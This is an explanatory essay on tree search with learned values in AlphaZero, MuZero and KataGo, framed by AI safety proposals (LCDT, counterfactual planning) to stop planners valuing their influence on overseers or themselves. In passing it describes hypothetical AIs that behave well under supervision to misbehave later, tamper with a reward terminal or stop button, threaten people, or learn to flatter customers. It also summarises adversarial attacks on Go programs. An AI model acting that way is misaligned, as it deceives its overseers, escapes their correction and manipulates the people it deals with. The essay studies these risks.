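# Learned values and policy priors in tree search, and how they carry an agent's influence on itself

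## Fixed planners, learned evaluations and choice that ignores its own influence

Tree search chooses actions by looking ahead. A program uses a model of its situation to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, scores the outcomes, and plays the first action of the best sequence. In DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero, programmers wrote the search, while a neural network that learns from the system's own games scores the outcomes and guides which moves the search examines first. The search is a fixed planner because it picks the actions and training never changes it.

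Some AI safety researchers want planners to follow a rule, here called influence-blind choice, under which a planner chooses each action as if it had no effect on other agents' decisions or on the planner's own later decisions. The rule is fairly easy to write into a search procedure, but its effect is less clear when the search gets its scores from a network that has learned from the agent's own behaviour. Explaining this difficulty requires a few distinctions from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards.

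### Values, and whose behaviour they assume

Reinforcement learning describes the world at each moment by a state *s*. In chess the state would be the position on the board and whose turn it is. The agent takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward *r*. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a high return, which Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the sum of the rewards from now on, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ, the discount:

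$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps away counts for 0.86. At γ = 0, rewards after the present step count for nothing, so the agent is myopic.

The value of a state is the return to expect from it, and that depends on who makes the choices afterwards. The on-policy value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return if policy π goes on acting from *s*. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* first and follows π from then on. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return that any policy could achieve, and it obeys an equation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

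$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[\, R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \,\big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for the action and $s'$ is the state that follows. The equation for the on-policy value is almost the same, but it has an average over the actions π would take instead of the maximum.

A corridor of three cells shows what the replacement does. The agent can step left or right, and the episode ends when it leaves by either end. Leaving by the right end gives a reward of 1, and leaving by the left end gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values of the cells, from left to right, are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the agent always steps right in the first two cells but turns back half the time in the last one, the on-policy values drop to about 0.68, 0.76 and 0.84. The corridor and the rewards are the same, so the drop comes entirely from what the agent will do later.

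### Learning a value from experience

An agent that does not know how its world works cannot solve these equations, so it estimates values from what happens to it. One method is to play each episode to the end and average the returns. Temporal-difference learning is quicker off the mark. After every single step it nudges the estimate for the state the agent has just left towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the state it has just reached:

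$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves an estimate towards its target. Suppose the current estimates are 0.5 for the middle cell of the corridor and 0.8 for the right-hand cell, and the agent steps from the middle to the right without any reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 0.22 above the old estimate, so with η = 0.1 the new estimate for the middle cell is 0.522. The estimate rose without a reward, purely because the neighbouring estimate was higher. This is called bootstrapping, and Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes such methods as updating "estimates based in part on other learned estimates". Whatever went into the later estimate, including mistakes and habits, therefore also affects the earlier one.

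How much the agent's own behavior affects the values it learns depends on which next action the learning target uses. Sarsa and Q-learning are two standard algorithms for learning action values. Suppose that in the right-hand cell the current action values are 1 for stepping out and 0.81 for turning back, and that the agent arrives from the middle cell and then turns back. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next, so its target is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, whatever the agent does next, so its target is 0.9 × 1, or 0.9.

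Sarsa is therefore an on-policy method, because it estimates the value of the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the data. Q-learning is off-policy, because it learns about one policy from data that another produced. With a small table like this one, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values as long as every action continues to be tried in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. This guarantee doesn't hold when a neural network replaces the table. Murphy warns that the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, called the deadly triad, can make the estimates diverge.

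### Looking ahead, and stopping

Tree search starts at the current state, the root. It lists the possible actions, uses the rules of the game (or a learned model) to compute where each one leads, and repeats this from each new state. The number of sequences grows quickly. With thirty options at every turn, looking four turns ahead already produces 810,000 of them. The search therefore stops at certain states, called leaves, and estimates the return still to come from each. This estimate is the leaf value. The search then carries the leaf values back towards the root, adding the rewards along the way. In the simplest version, each earlier state takes the score of its best action, whereas Monte Carlo tree search keeps a running average over the lines it has tried. The agent takes one action, observes the new state and searches again.

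Tree search can use a value network to estimate the values of leaves, so it doesn't need to look as far ahead. It can also use a policy prior, a neural network's probabilities over actions, to focus on promising branches and explore fewer of the others. AlphaZero learns both by playing games against itself.

Suppose the agent is in the middle cell of the corridor and gets a one-time offer of 0.8 to stop there. A one-step search compares 0.8 with 0.9 times the leaf value of the right-hand cell. If the leaf value is the optimal one, that product is 0.9 and the agent walks on. If it is the on-policy value of the agent that dithers, the product is 0.76 and the agent takes the offer. The search code is identical in both cases. The decision changes because the on-policy leaf value includes the effect of dithering beyond the point where the search stops.

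If the same search also chooses the move in the right-hand cell, the agent will step straight out, because that is worth 1 and turning back is worth only 0.68. The estimate of 0.84 then no longer matches how the agent behaves, and training further on episodes where the search chooses the moves should raise it towards 1. In systems of this type, the behaviour policy is usually the network and the search together, and a value estimate that lags behind this combined policy can mislead for a while before further training corrects it.

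### The case for ignoring one's own influence

People generally deceive someone to change what that person will do. Similarly, an AI system that behaved well under supervision in order to misbehave after release would gain by changing the decisions of its overseers and its own later self. If the agent's choice rule assigns no gain to changing those decisions, the agent seems to have no reason to deceive or manipulate anyone.

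Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, two alignment researchers, took this approach in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). They argue that nobody has defined deception well enough to forbid exactly that, and that a system much cleverer than its overseers could evade them anyway. They therefore propose forbidding something broader and simpler that includes deception. They decided against setting the discount to zero, the seemingly obvious candidate, citing experiments by David Krueger and colleagues in which learners with no stake in later steps could still act as if they had one.

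One of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems shows the behaviour they want to exclude. In each round, an agent scores by matching a human's move, and it knows in advance what the human will do in every round but the last. In the last round, the human copies the agent's move if the agent got every earlier round wrong, and moves at random otherwise. If the last round is worth enough, an ordinary planner will deliberately get every earlier round wrong to guarantee a match in the last.

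Their remedy is lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT, a variant of the standard theory on which an agent picks the action with the best causal consequences. Before choosing, an LCDT agent takes its causal model of the world and cuts the last link in every path from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It replaces the missing input with a fixed prior over its own action, so the other decisions still have probabilities, but these no longer vary with what the agent does. In the matching game, the agent now calculates no benefit from failing deliberately, so it tries to succeed in every round. The agent makes the cut only when choosing. Between choices, it can keep learning an accurate model in which its actions do affect people.

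LCDT severely limits what an agent can do, as Shimi and Hubinger admit. An LCDT agent cannot even ask someone to open a door, because it calculates that the request would change nothing. They think LCDT is mainly useful for simulating other systems, and commenters disputed whether a world model with these causal links cut makes sense. An LCDT agent can still pursue a distant result as long as no agent's decision lies on the path to it, so LCDT is not myopic in the narrow sense of caring only about the current reward.

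### A rule that people can read

One could train a network until it behaves as though it followed LCDT, but its behaviour would not show what it computes. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) distinguished hard-coded tree search with learned heuristics, then the best approach to Go, chess and shogi, from a network that has learned to carry out some search of its own within its weights. They thought it would be hard to establish whether a given network does this, partly because researchers can learn little from reading the weights and partly because "optimizer" has no precise general definition. Establishing which decision theory such a hidden search follows would presumably be harder still.

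With a fixed planner the matter looks much simpler. A programmer can find the lines that compare the scores, check that the model has lost the right links before the comparison happens, and rely on training to leave those lines alone. That is most of the appeal. (Other researchers limit an agent's foresight through training instead, as in the method MONA, which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025).)

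Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the most explicit designs for such a planner. The paper separates what the agent has learned from the world in which it plans, which most agent designs treat as the same thing. A learning system uses past observations to build a predictor *L*, which approximates how the environment responds to actions. The planner uses *L* to build a "planning world", finds the best policy in it, and performs the resulting action in the real world. If the planning world is the agent's best projection, this is ordinary planning. A counterfactual planner first edits the planning world to differ from what the agent has learned. The mildest edit ends the planning world after *N* steps, although the agent will keep acting forever. Another removes the mechanism by which a stop button halts the agent. The planner may still predict that somebody will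 press the button, but the agent keeps acting in the planning world, so it gains nothing directly by guarding the button.

In Holtman's example, people can use an input terminal to replace the agent's reward function while it runs. The current function gives one point per paperclip. The agent can either make ten paperclips or use its actuators to type in a new function that gives 10^10000 points per step. An ordinary planner would type in the new function, because that loses ten points now but gains 10^10000 per step from the next step on. Holtman changes the planning world so that the current function also scores every future step. Typing then loses ten points and gains nothing later, so the agent makes the paperclips. The predictor needs no change and can still correctly forecast that typing would alter the terminal's setting.

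He also gives a test for such designs. The planning agent is indifferent to some quantity *X* if changing *X*'s behavior in any way would leave the plan's expected utility the same. This is guaranteed when no chain of arrows in the diagram runs from a decision through *X* to a reward, which a person can check by eye. In a comment on Shimi and Hubinger's post, Holtman placed LCDT in the same family because it takes an accurate causal model, cuts links to get a second one, and plans in the second.

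The agent could still do harm, as Holtman acknowledges. A planner built to make paperclips might calculate that threatening people gets more paperclips made, and that threats succeed more often when those people can't reach the button. The edit removes the direct incentive to control the button, but not this indirect one.

### Three routes back in

The planning worlds in Holtman's designs never use a model of the agent's own policy. He points out that a learning system could extract one from the observational record, since every entry pairs a state with the action the agent took there. He also says his planners could be built by modifying existing model-based reinforcement learning systems, which plan with a model of the environment. But AlphaZero and its relatives stop the look-ahead early and use a value network to estimate the rest, while his agent definitions contain no learned value.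 A planner built from such a system might therefore cut a link inside the tree while the value estimate at the leaf still reflects it.

Self-influence is the effect of an agent's actions or policy on its own later choices, on others who respond to it, or on the data it learns from. Each of these effects might enter a learned evaluation by a separate route, and blocking one route need not block the others.

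In the corridor case, an action has its influence through the agent's own later choices. An on-policy leaf value averages over what the agent tends to do from that state onwards. Using the optimal value instead removes the bad habits but does not make the value influence-blind, because it still assumes that the agent will later respond perfectly to whatever state the present action brings about. A policy prior learned from past choices can also carry the agent's habits, because it sends the search first to branches that resemble those choices.

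Influence on other agents can affect a planner's choices even if no part of the planner represents another agent. For example, a program might sell things by telephone and learn from its own calls. If flattered customers buy more, the states that follow flattery acquire high values, and a search that ends in such a state will favour flattery even if its model treats the customer's next decision as something the program cannot influence. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent with the roles reversed. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual treatment, which is to count the opponent as part of the environment, though this environment changes whenever the agent learns.

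The agent also influences the data it learns from, since its policy determines what it observes. An agent that never enters the right-hand cell of the corridor has no evidence of what lies beyond it, and its estimate for that cell is whatever the network produces. This influence on the data can make the model of the environment wrong, as well as the values. Holtman notes that a predictor can match the observational record perfectly while ignoring the action, for instance by storing a giant table of which state followed which. Such a predictor would be useless for planning, but random exploration and a preference for simpler predictors usually rule it out.

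How much this matters in a working system has to be tested, and the corridor example suggests that the answer will vary. The dithering agent's low leaf value would fade once the search took over the moves, whereas the customers would go on responding to flattery. A programmer can verify that the planner's code is fixed and that it cuts every link the rule names. But if the planner's evaluations are learned from the agent's own play, these checks may not show that the planner ignores the agent's own influence.

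## AlphaZero: move probabilities and position values learned from self-play

AlphaZero is a good system for studying these routes because its programmers supplied the rules of the game and a single neural network holds everything it learns. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it separately on chess, shogi and Go, starting from random play each time. Within 24 hours it could beat a champion program at each game. In chess it examined 80,000 positions per second, while its opponent, Stockfish, examined 70 million. Examining so few positions works only if they are the right ones, so the search depends heavily on what the network has learned.

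The network takes a position and returns a probability for every move, which is the policy prior. It also returns a number between −1 (a sure loss) and 1 (a sure win) that estimates how the game will end.

### How the search and the training work

To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a fixed number of simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree built so far. At every position *x* on the way, it takes the move *a* with the highest score under a formula called PUCT (predictor plus upper confidence bound for trees). Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, write the score as

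$$Q(x,a) + c \, P(a|x)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(x)}}{1 + n(x,a)}$$

*Q* is the average leaf value from earlier simulations that took this move, and *P* is the move's prior probability. The search has tried this move *n* times from this position, and all the moves together *N* times. The constant *c* sets the weight given to exploration. The first term favours moves that have led to high values, and the second is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks each time the search tries the move.

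The walk ends when it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The program adds that position and runs the network on it once. The move probabilities become the priors for later walks through the position, and the value estimate becomes the leaf value. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the actual result as the leaf value instead. The program then goes back up the path and updates the average *Q* of every move on it, switching the sign at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

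When the simulations run out, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities π. It plays either the most visited move or a random one drawn in proportion to the counts. The same search then picks the other side's move, and so on to the end of the game, which the rules score as *z* = 1, 0 or −1. Training changes the network's weights θ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + \kappa \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

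The first term pulls the value estimate *v* towards the result of the game. The second pulls the move probabilities **p** towards the search's visit counts, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network immediately goes to work on the next games. (AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, was more cautious and let a new network generate games only after it had beaten the best earlier one by a set margin.)

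The value target *z* is on-policy because the network and the search together chose every move between the position and the result. It is not bootstrapped, because it comes from the rules and contains no later estimate by the network. Leaf values still affect *z* indirectly, since they help decide which moves the players make. Some related systems do use later estimates in their targets. MuZero, which replaces the rules with a learned model, can bootstrap its targets, and the open-source Go program KataGo trains its network on some additional targets that average the search's later values. According to KataGo's documentation, these averages reach roughly 6, 16 and 50 turns ahead.

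### A worked example with two moves

Suppose a position has two moves, with prior probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Every leaf below the first move has value 0.5 and every leaf below the second has value 0.6, so the second move is better. Let *c* be 1.25.

After 50 simulations the first move has 41 visits and the second has 9. One can check this by comparing the scores, because PUCT always visits the move that is ahead and so keeps the two nearly level:

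$$0.5 + 1.25 \times 0.9 \times \tfrac{\sqrt{50}}{42} \approx 0.689 \qquad 0.6 + 1.25 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{\sqrt{50}}{10} \approx 0.688$$

If the program stops here and plays the most visited move, it plays the worse one, even though the better move already has the higher average value. The visit counts become equal near 396 simulations. After 800, the better move has about 504 visits and the worse one about 296, with both scores near 0.607. After 10,000, the worse move's share of visits is down to about 11%.

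Even when each search is short, several rounds of training can correct a prior that favors the worse move, provided that the leaf values are right. If the network learned to match the visit shares after 50 simulations exactly, its new priors would be 0.82 and 0.18. Another 50 simulations from those priors give 35 and 15 visits, the next round gives 28 and 22, and in the fourth round the better move leads by 29 to 21.

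Training can reinforce the search's mistakes. KataGo's documentation explains that if the search keeps undervaluing a tactic, the recent games all reflect the mistake, and the prior for the tactical move falls almost to zero. It shows a position in which an older network gave the correct move a prior of 0.008%. With *c* at 1.25 as above, the bonus for a move with that prior would reach 0.1 only after a million simulations. To counter this problem, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the priors at the root of each training search. KataGo does the same but directs half of the noise to moves whose priors are still noticeably higher than those of obviously bad moves. It also flattens the root priors slightly, so that a move's prior doesn't shrink over training unless the search finds evidence against the move.

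### What the search is optimising

The designers of AlphaZero chose PUCT by hand. Grill and colleagues showed that it approximately solves a problem already familiar from other reinforcement learning methods, which is to find the policy that scores best after a penalty for departing from the prior. They first define the search's empirical policy, counting one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero:

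$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{1 + n(a)}{|A| + N}$$

Here |*A*| is the number of moves available. With this definition, the PUCT score becomes $Q(a) + \lambda_N P(a)/\hat\pi(a)$, where $\lambda_N = c\sqrt{N}/(|A|+N)$. They then show that each new visit goes to the move that most improves the following objective, so that $\hat\pi$ follows its exact solution:

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y} \Big[ \sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(P, y) \Big]$$

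KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy *y* is from the prior *P*. It is zero when they are equal and grows without limit as *y* abandons a move that *P* supports. The solution is

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

with the number α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. There is a simple way to read this. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that $\bar\pi$ is essentially the policy at which all the moves have the same PUCT score, and α is that common score.

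In the two-move example, λ is 0.170 after 50 simulations, and the exact solution gives the moves probabilities of 0.81 and 0.19. The visit counts of 41 and 9, with the extra visits included, give the same probabilities. After 800 simulations, λ has dropped to 0.044 and both methods give 0.37 and 0.63.

The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so a long search relies mostly on the values and a short one stays close to the prior. Grill and colleagues also tried replacing the visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, this helped a lot at 5 simulations per move, but the two versions performed about equally with 24 or more.

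The prior still matters in a long search because the formula applies at every position in the tree, and a position a few moves below the root gets only a small part of the total visits. After 800 simulations from the root, the replies that the root decision depends on may have had only twenty or thirty visits each, so the prior strongly influences which lines the search examines there.

### Whose game the value predicts

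The value network estimates the result if copies of the current player play both sides from the current position onward. The estimate therefore includes two kinds of self-influence, through the agent's own later moves and through the replies of an opponent that plays exactly as the agent does. The agent also influences its training data, because the network trains only on positions reached in its own games and any that the developers add by hand.

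The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, had to deal with some of these effects. Its network predicts separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Training games include deliberately induced blunders, so a game's result reflects those blunders as well as the merits of the position. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that the project now corrects for the blunders when it processes the training data, to make the predictions realistic.

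According to the same post, several of the project's strong networks estimate a draw chance of about 58% from the starting position. Silver and colleagues mention the common belief that chess is a draw under best play. If so, the other 42% is the predicted chance that a player will lose through later mistakes.

Leela Chess Zero also lets the user set the strength of the two players. Its contempt setting takes their Elo ratings (the standard scale of playing strength) and adjusts the network's win, draw and loss chances to match before the search uses them. A position that is likely to be drawn then gets a higher chance of winning against a weaker player than the network gave it. According to the release notes, Leela then plays more aggressively against weaker opponents, chooses openings that avoid draws, and can play with a piece missing from the start. For a game without a knight, the developers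 suggest a rating advantage of 250 points. They report reasonable play even without a rook and a knight, but poor play when a bishop is missing.

Contempt changes the position values but not the policy prior, so the developers advise searching at least 10,000 positions to get the intended effect. As the worked example suggests, the new values have to overcome a prior that the network learned from games between equals. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) also describes a bug in the first version that weakened the effect for networks that predict many draws.

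KataGo's training includes games between players of unequal strength. In *KataGo new run*, its developer, lightvector (2020), described a new batch of self-play games in which one side searched more than the other but started at a disadvantage, such as giving the other side extra stones. An additional network input marks which side searches more. Normally, lightvector explained, both sides look for positions that would be favourable "if the rest of the game were played by equal players". In the new games, each side looks for positions that would favour it when one player is stronger than the other.

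In actual handicap games, both sides get the normal amount of search in the tree and only the marker differs, but KataGo's style still changed. In even games, it still tended to invade the corners early at the 3-3 points. In games with a large handicap, it stopped opening with all four of these invasions. After watching the program play for a few days, lightvector guessed that they settle the position too quickly and make things easy for a weaker opponent.

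Neither project reports win rates with and without its change, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But in both, as in the corridor, changing the players that the value estimate assumes changes the moves.

### The convergence reply

There is a good reason to think that none of this matters much in the long run, at least in games like chess and Go. They are two-player zero-sum games with perfect information, which means that one side's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole position. In such a game, one can in principle work backwards from the final positions and give every position a value that doesn't refer to any particular player:

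$$V^*(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a V^*(s_a) & \text{if it is the agent's move} \\ \min_a V^*(s_a) & \text{if it is the opponent's move} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move *a*. The equation contains no policy. An agent that follows it is guaranteed at least $V^*$ against any opponent. The agent assumes its opponent will always make the most damaging reply, so it never counts on a mistake and has nothing to gain from trying to manipulate such an opponent.

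Self-play should drive the network towards these values. The search usually plays better than the raw network. Training moves the network towards the search, so the next search starts from a better network. If the program misjudges a position in its own favour, the copy on the other side is rewarded for finding the refutation, and the lost games correct the estimate. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. At that point the copies play perfectly, so the result if they play on is the same as the result under best play. The prior also becomes harmless, because all distributions over optimal moves are equally good.

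On this view, contempt and handicap training work only because the engines are still some way from perfect. Under $V^*$, a drawn position is a draw however hard it is to defend, so a perfect engine would have no winning chances to rescale. The engines do seem to be getting closer to perfect play, as AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish.

The reply is correct in theory, although, as in the corridor, an optimal value is still not an influence-blind one. The reply also doesn't carry over to games with hidden information, such as poker, where the value of a situation can depend on how the agent is known to play. In the games it does cover, the question is whether real programs get close enough to the ideal, including in positions that their own games don't reach.

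### Attacks on Go programs

KataGo should be a favourable case for the reply, since it plays far above human level at a game that meets all the conditions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat it. Their adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's network to choose the move. It could query that network but could not see its weights. The adversary thus planned around how its moves would influence another agent's decisions, using an accurate model of that agent's responses.

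The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing, then trained a second adversary using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (roughly, positions searched), a setting at which KataGo is well beyond the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

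Amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. This could not happen if KataGo played close to optimally. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. AlphaZero also seems vulnerable. Wang and colleagues cite Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

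When KataGo loses one of these games, it predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and its value estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The estimate might be accurate for games between copies, if both copies overlook the capture, or it might be wrong even for those, because the games never reached such positions and so the network could not learn from them. The first attempt at a defence mainly supports the second explanation. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Ordinary games between copies taught the network to counter the attack once some began from these positions, so the agent's influence on its own training data had probably caused most of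 the error.

The repair gave little protection beyond the positions it covered. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it beat the defended network again with a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own programme of added positions, which had grown since the earlier test. The second was a nine-round arms race in which the defender trained partly on games against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which might misjudge large rings because it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. The replacement was a vision transformer, trained from scratch by self-play until it reached top human level. The table also includes a figure from *Beyond the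 Board* (2024), an account of the same research.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, with added positions | new ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
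| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Defender after nine rounds | last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Defender after nine rounds | separately trained ring | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Defender after nine rounds | same ring attack | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
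| Vision transformer | new ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

None of the defences held against a freshly trained attacker, although all of the rings look much alike to a human player. The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack, and more search usually helped, which makes sense because a deeper search replaces some leaf values with what happens on the board. The separately trained attack on the nine-round defender nearly stopped working at 4,096 visits. But the attackers still took little compute to train compared with their targets, and the one trained against the nine-round defender used less than 5% of that defender's training compute.

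With convolutional networks ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely explanation. A program that only plays opponents with the same strength and way of reasoning may develop habits that those games don't test. They reached this view by elimination and acknowledge that the cause could instead be deep learning in general. They suggest training against a population of varied opponents, or using methods that directly seek an equilibrium, as DeepMind's DeepNash did for the board game Stratego. Neither approach has had a comparable test on a top Go program.

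The convergence reply holds up reasonably well for positions that strong players normally reach, but fails badly in some they don't. The second finding is more worrying for a planner that relies on learned values, because an opponent can deliberately steer the game into those positions with almost no warning from the value estimate.

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and the program has continued to train since. Its May 2026 release added experimental support for training transformers (KataGo, 2026). Since the vision transformer was also vulnerable, there is little reason to expect that switching to transformers alone would make KataGo immune. Two more years of practice on ring positions may have helped more, but testing this would require training a new adversary against a current network.

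## MuZero: a model of the world fitted to the agent's own play

AlphaZero's play affects its training data but not the rules of chess used in its search, which programmers wrote. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, instead learns a model of what its actions lead to from the games it plays. The agent's behaviour therefore shapes the model inside the search as well as the leaf values and the policy prior.

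*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and it set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

### What MuZero learns, and from what

AlphaZero uses the rules to compute the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. In MuZero a neural network with three parts does all of this. The representation function *h* turns recent observations, such as the last 32 screen images of an Atari game, into an array of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value:

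$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The superscript is the number of imagined steps. The search is much the same as AlphaZero's, including its use of PUCT, except that each step down the tree calls *g* instead of applying the rules.

To train the network, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the observations up to its start, and feeds *g* the actions that the agent really took over the next five steps. At every step it compares the predicted reward with the real reward *u*, the predicted prior with the visit counts π from the search at that moment, and the predicted value with a target *z*:

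$$\text{loss}_t = c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, \ell_{\text{reward}}(r_t^k, u_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{prior}}(\mathbf{p}_t^k, \boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{value}}(v_t^k, z_{t+k}) \Big]$$

This loss trains hidden states only to support correct predictions of rewards, values and move probabilities, so they don't have to resemble the real next screen or board.

In Atari, the value target is an *n*-step bootstrapped return:

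$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Here ν is the value that the search computed *n* steps later, averaged over its tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues set *n* to 10 and γ to 0.997. If the agent scores nothing for ten steps and the search then estimates 1,000 points to come, the target is about 970. When rewards are rare, nearly the whole target comes from a later search estimate, which is based on the network's own leaf values. In board games the target is the final result, as in AlphaZero.

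Both kinds of target are on-policy, so they depend on how the agent picks its moves. In Atari, the agent samples each move with probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/*T*, and *T* falls from 1 to 0.5 and then 0.25 as training goes on. Suppose one move has 40 visits and another has 10. The agent plays the second move 20% of the time at first, then about 6%, and finally 0.4%. The value of a state can therefore rise during training simply because the agent makes fewer random moves from it, as with the corridor agent.

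In MuZero, the policy prior also has to steer the search away from illegal moves. The search gets the legal moves from the environment only at the root. Deeper in the tree every move is available, and Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on the network to learn "not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games. This works well for illegal moves, but a legal move that the agent never plays is also missing from those games, so the prior can't distinguish it from an illegal one.

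### Reanalyse: new targets on old data

The network improves throughout training, so the search results stored with old games go out of date. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore built a variant, Reanalyze (spelled Reanalyse in later papers), that returns to old states, searches again with the newest network, and trains on the new visit counts. It used these counts as policy targets in 80% of updates. With 200 million frames of play per game, a hundredth of the usual amount, it reached a median score of 731%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. The best earlier method with that much data had reached 431%.

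Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, worked out how far this makes the targets independent of old behaviour. A policy target depends only on the state and the newest network, so it doesn't matter who played the recorded game. A value target still adds several recorded rewards, which result from an older policy's actions, to a fresh estimate. In practice the recorded rewards seemed to help more than they hurt. The harder limit is that the network can't learn the reward of an action that never appears in the recordings, which restricts how far the search can improve on the old policy.

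Within that limit, a model fitted to one agent's behaviour can support play far better than that agent's. The same researchers trained a version called MuZero Unplugged entirely on recordings of another program, DQN, playing 46 Atari games. It scored at least as well as DQN in 44 of them.

MuZero Unplugged performed less consistently with little data. On 1% of the recordings, it beat the alternatives in three of five games, but in Pong it scored −16.2, not far above random play. Conservative Q-learning, a method that deliberately underestimates values, scored 19.3. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) investigates suspected weaknesses of MuZero Unplugged, including trouble with limited data coverage. Its method looks only one step ahead in the learned model instead of searching a tree, and it outperformed MuZero Unplugged by 43% on the Atari benchmark.

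### Equivalent for which policies?

A model can be wrong about most of the world and still be good enough to plan with. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) formalizes this by calling two models value equivalent if they yield the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as misspecified in a way that suits the task, correct about values even when it is wrong about observations.

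Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, gave a version that needs only a set of policies Π. A model is properly value equivalent if every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the real environment:

$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } \pi \in \Pi$$

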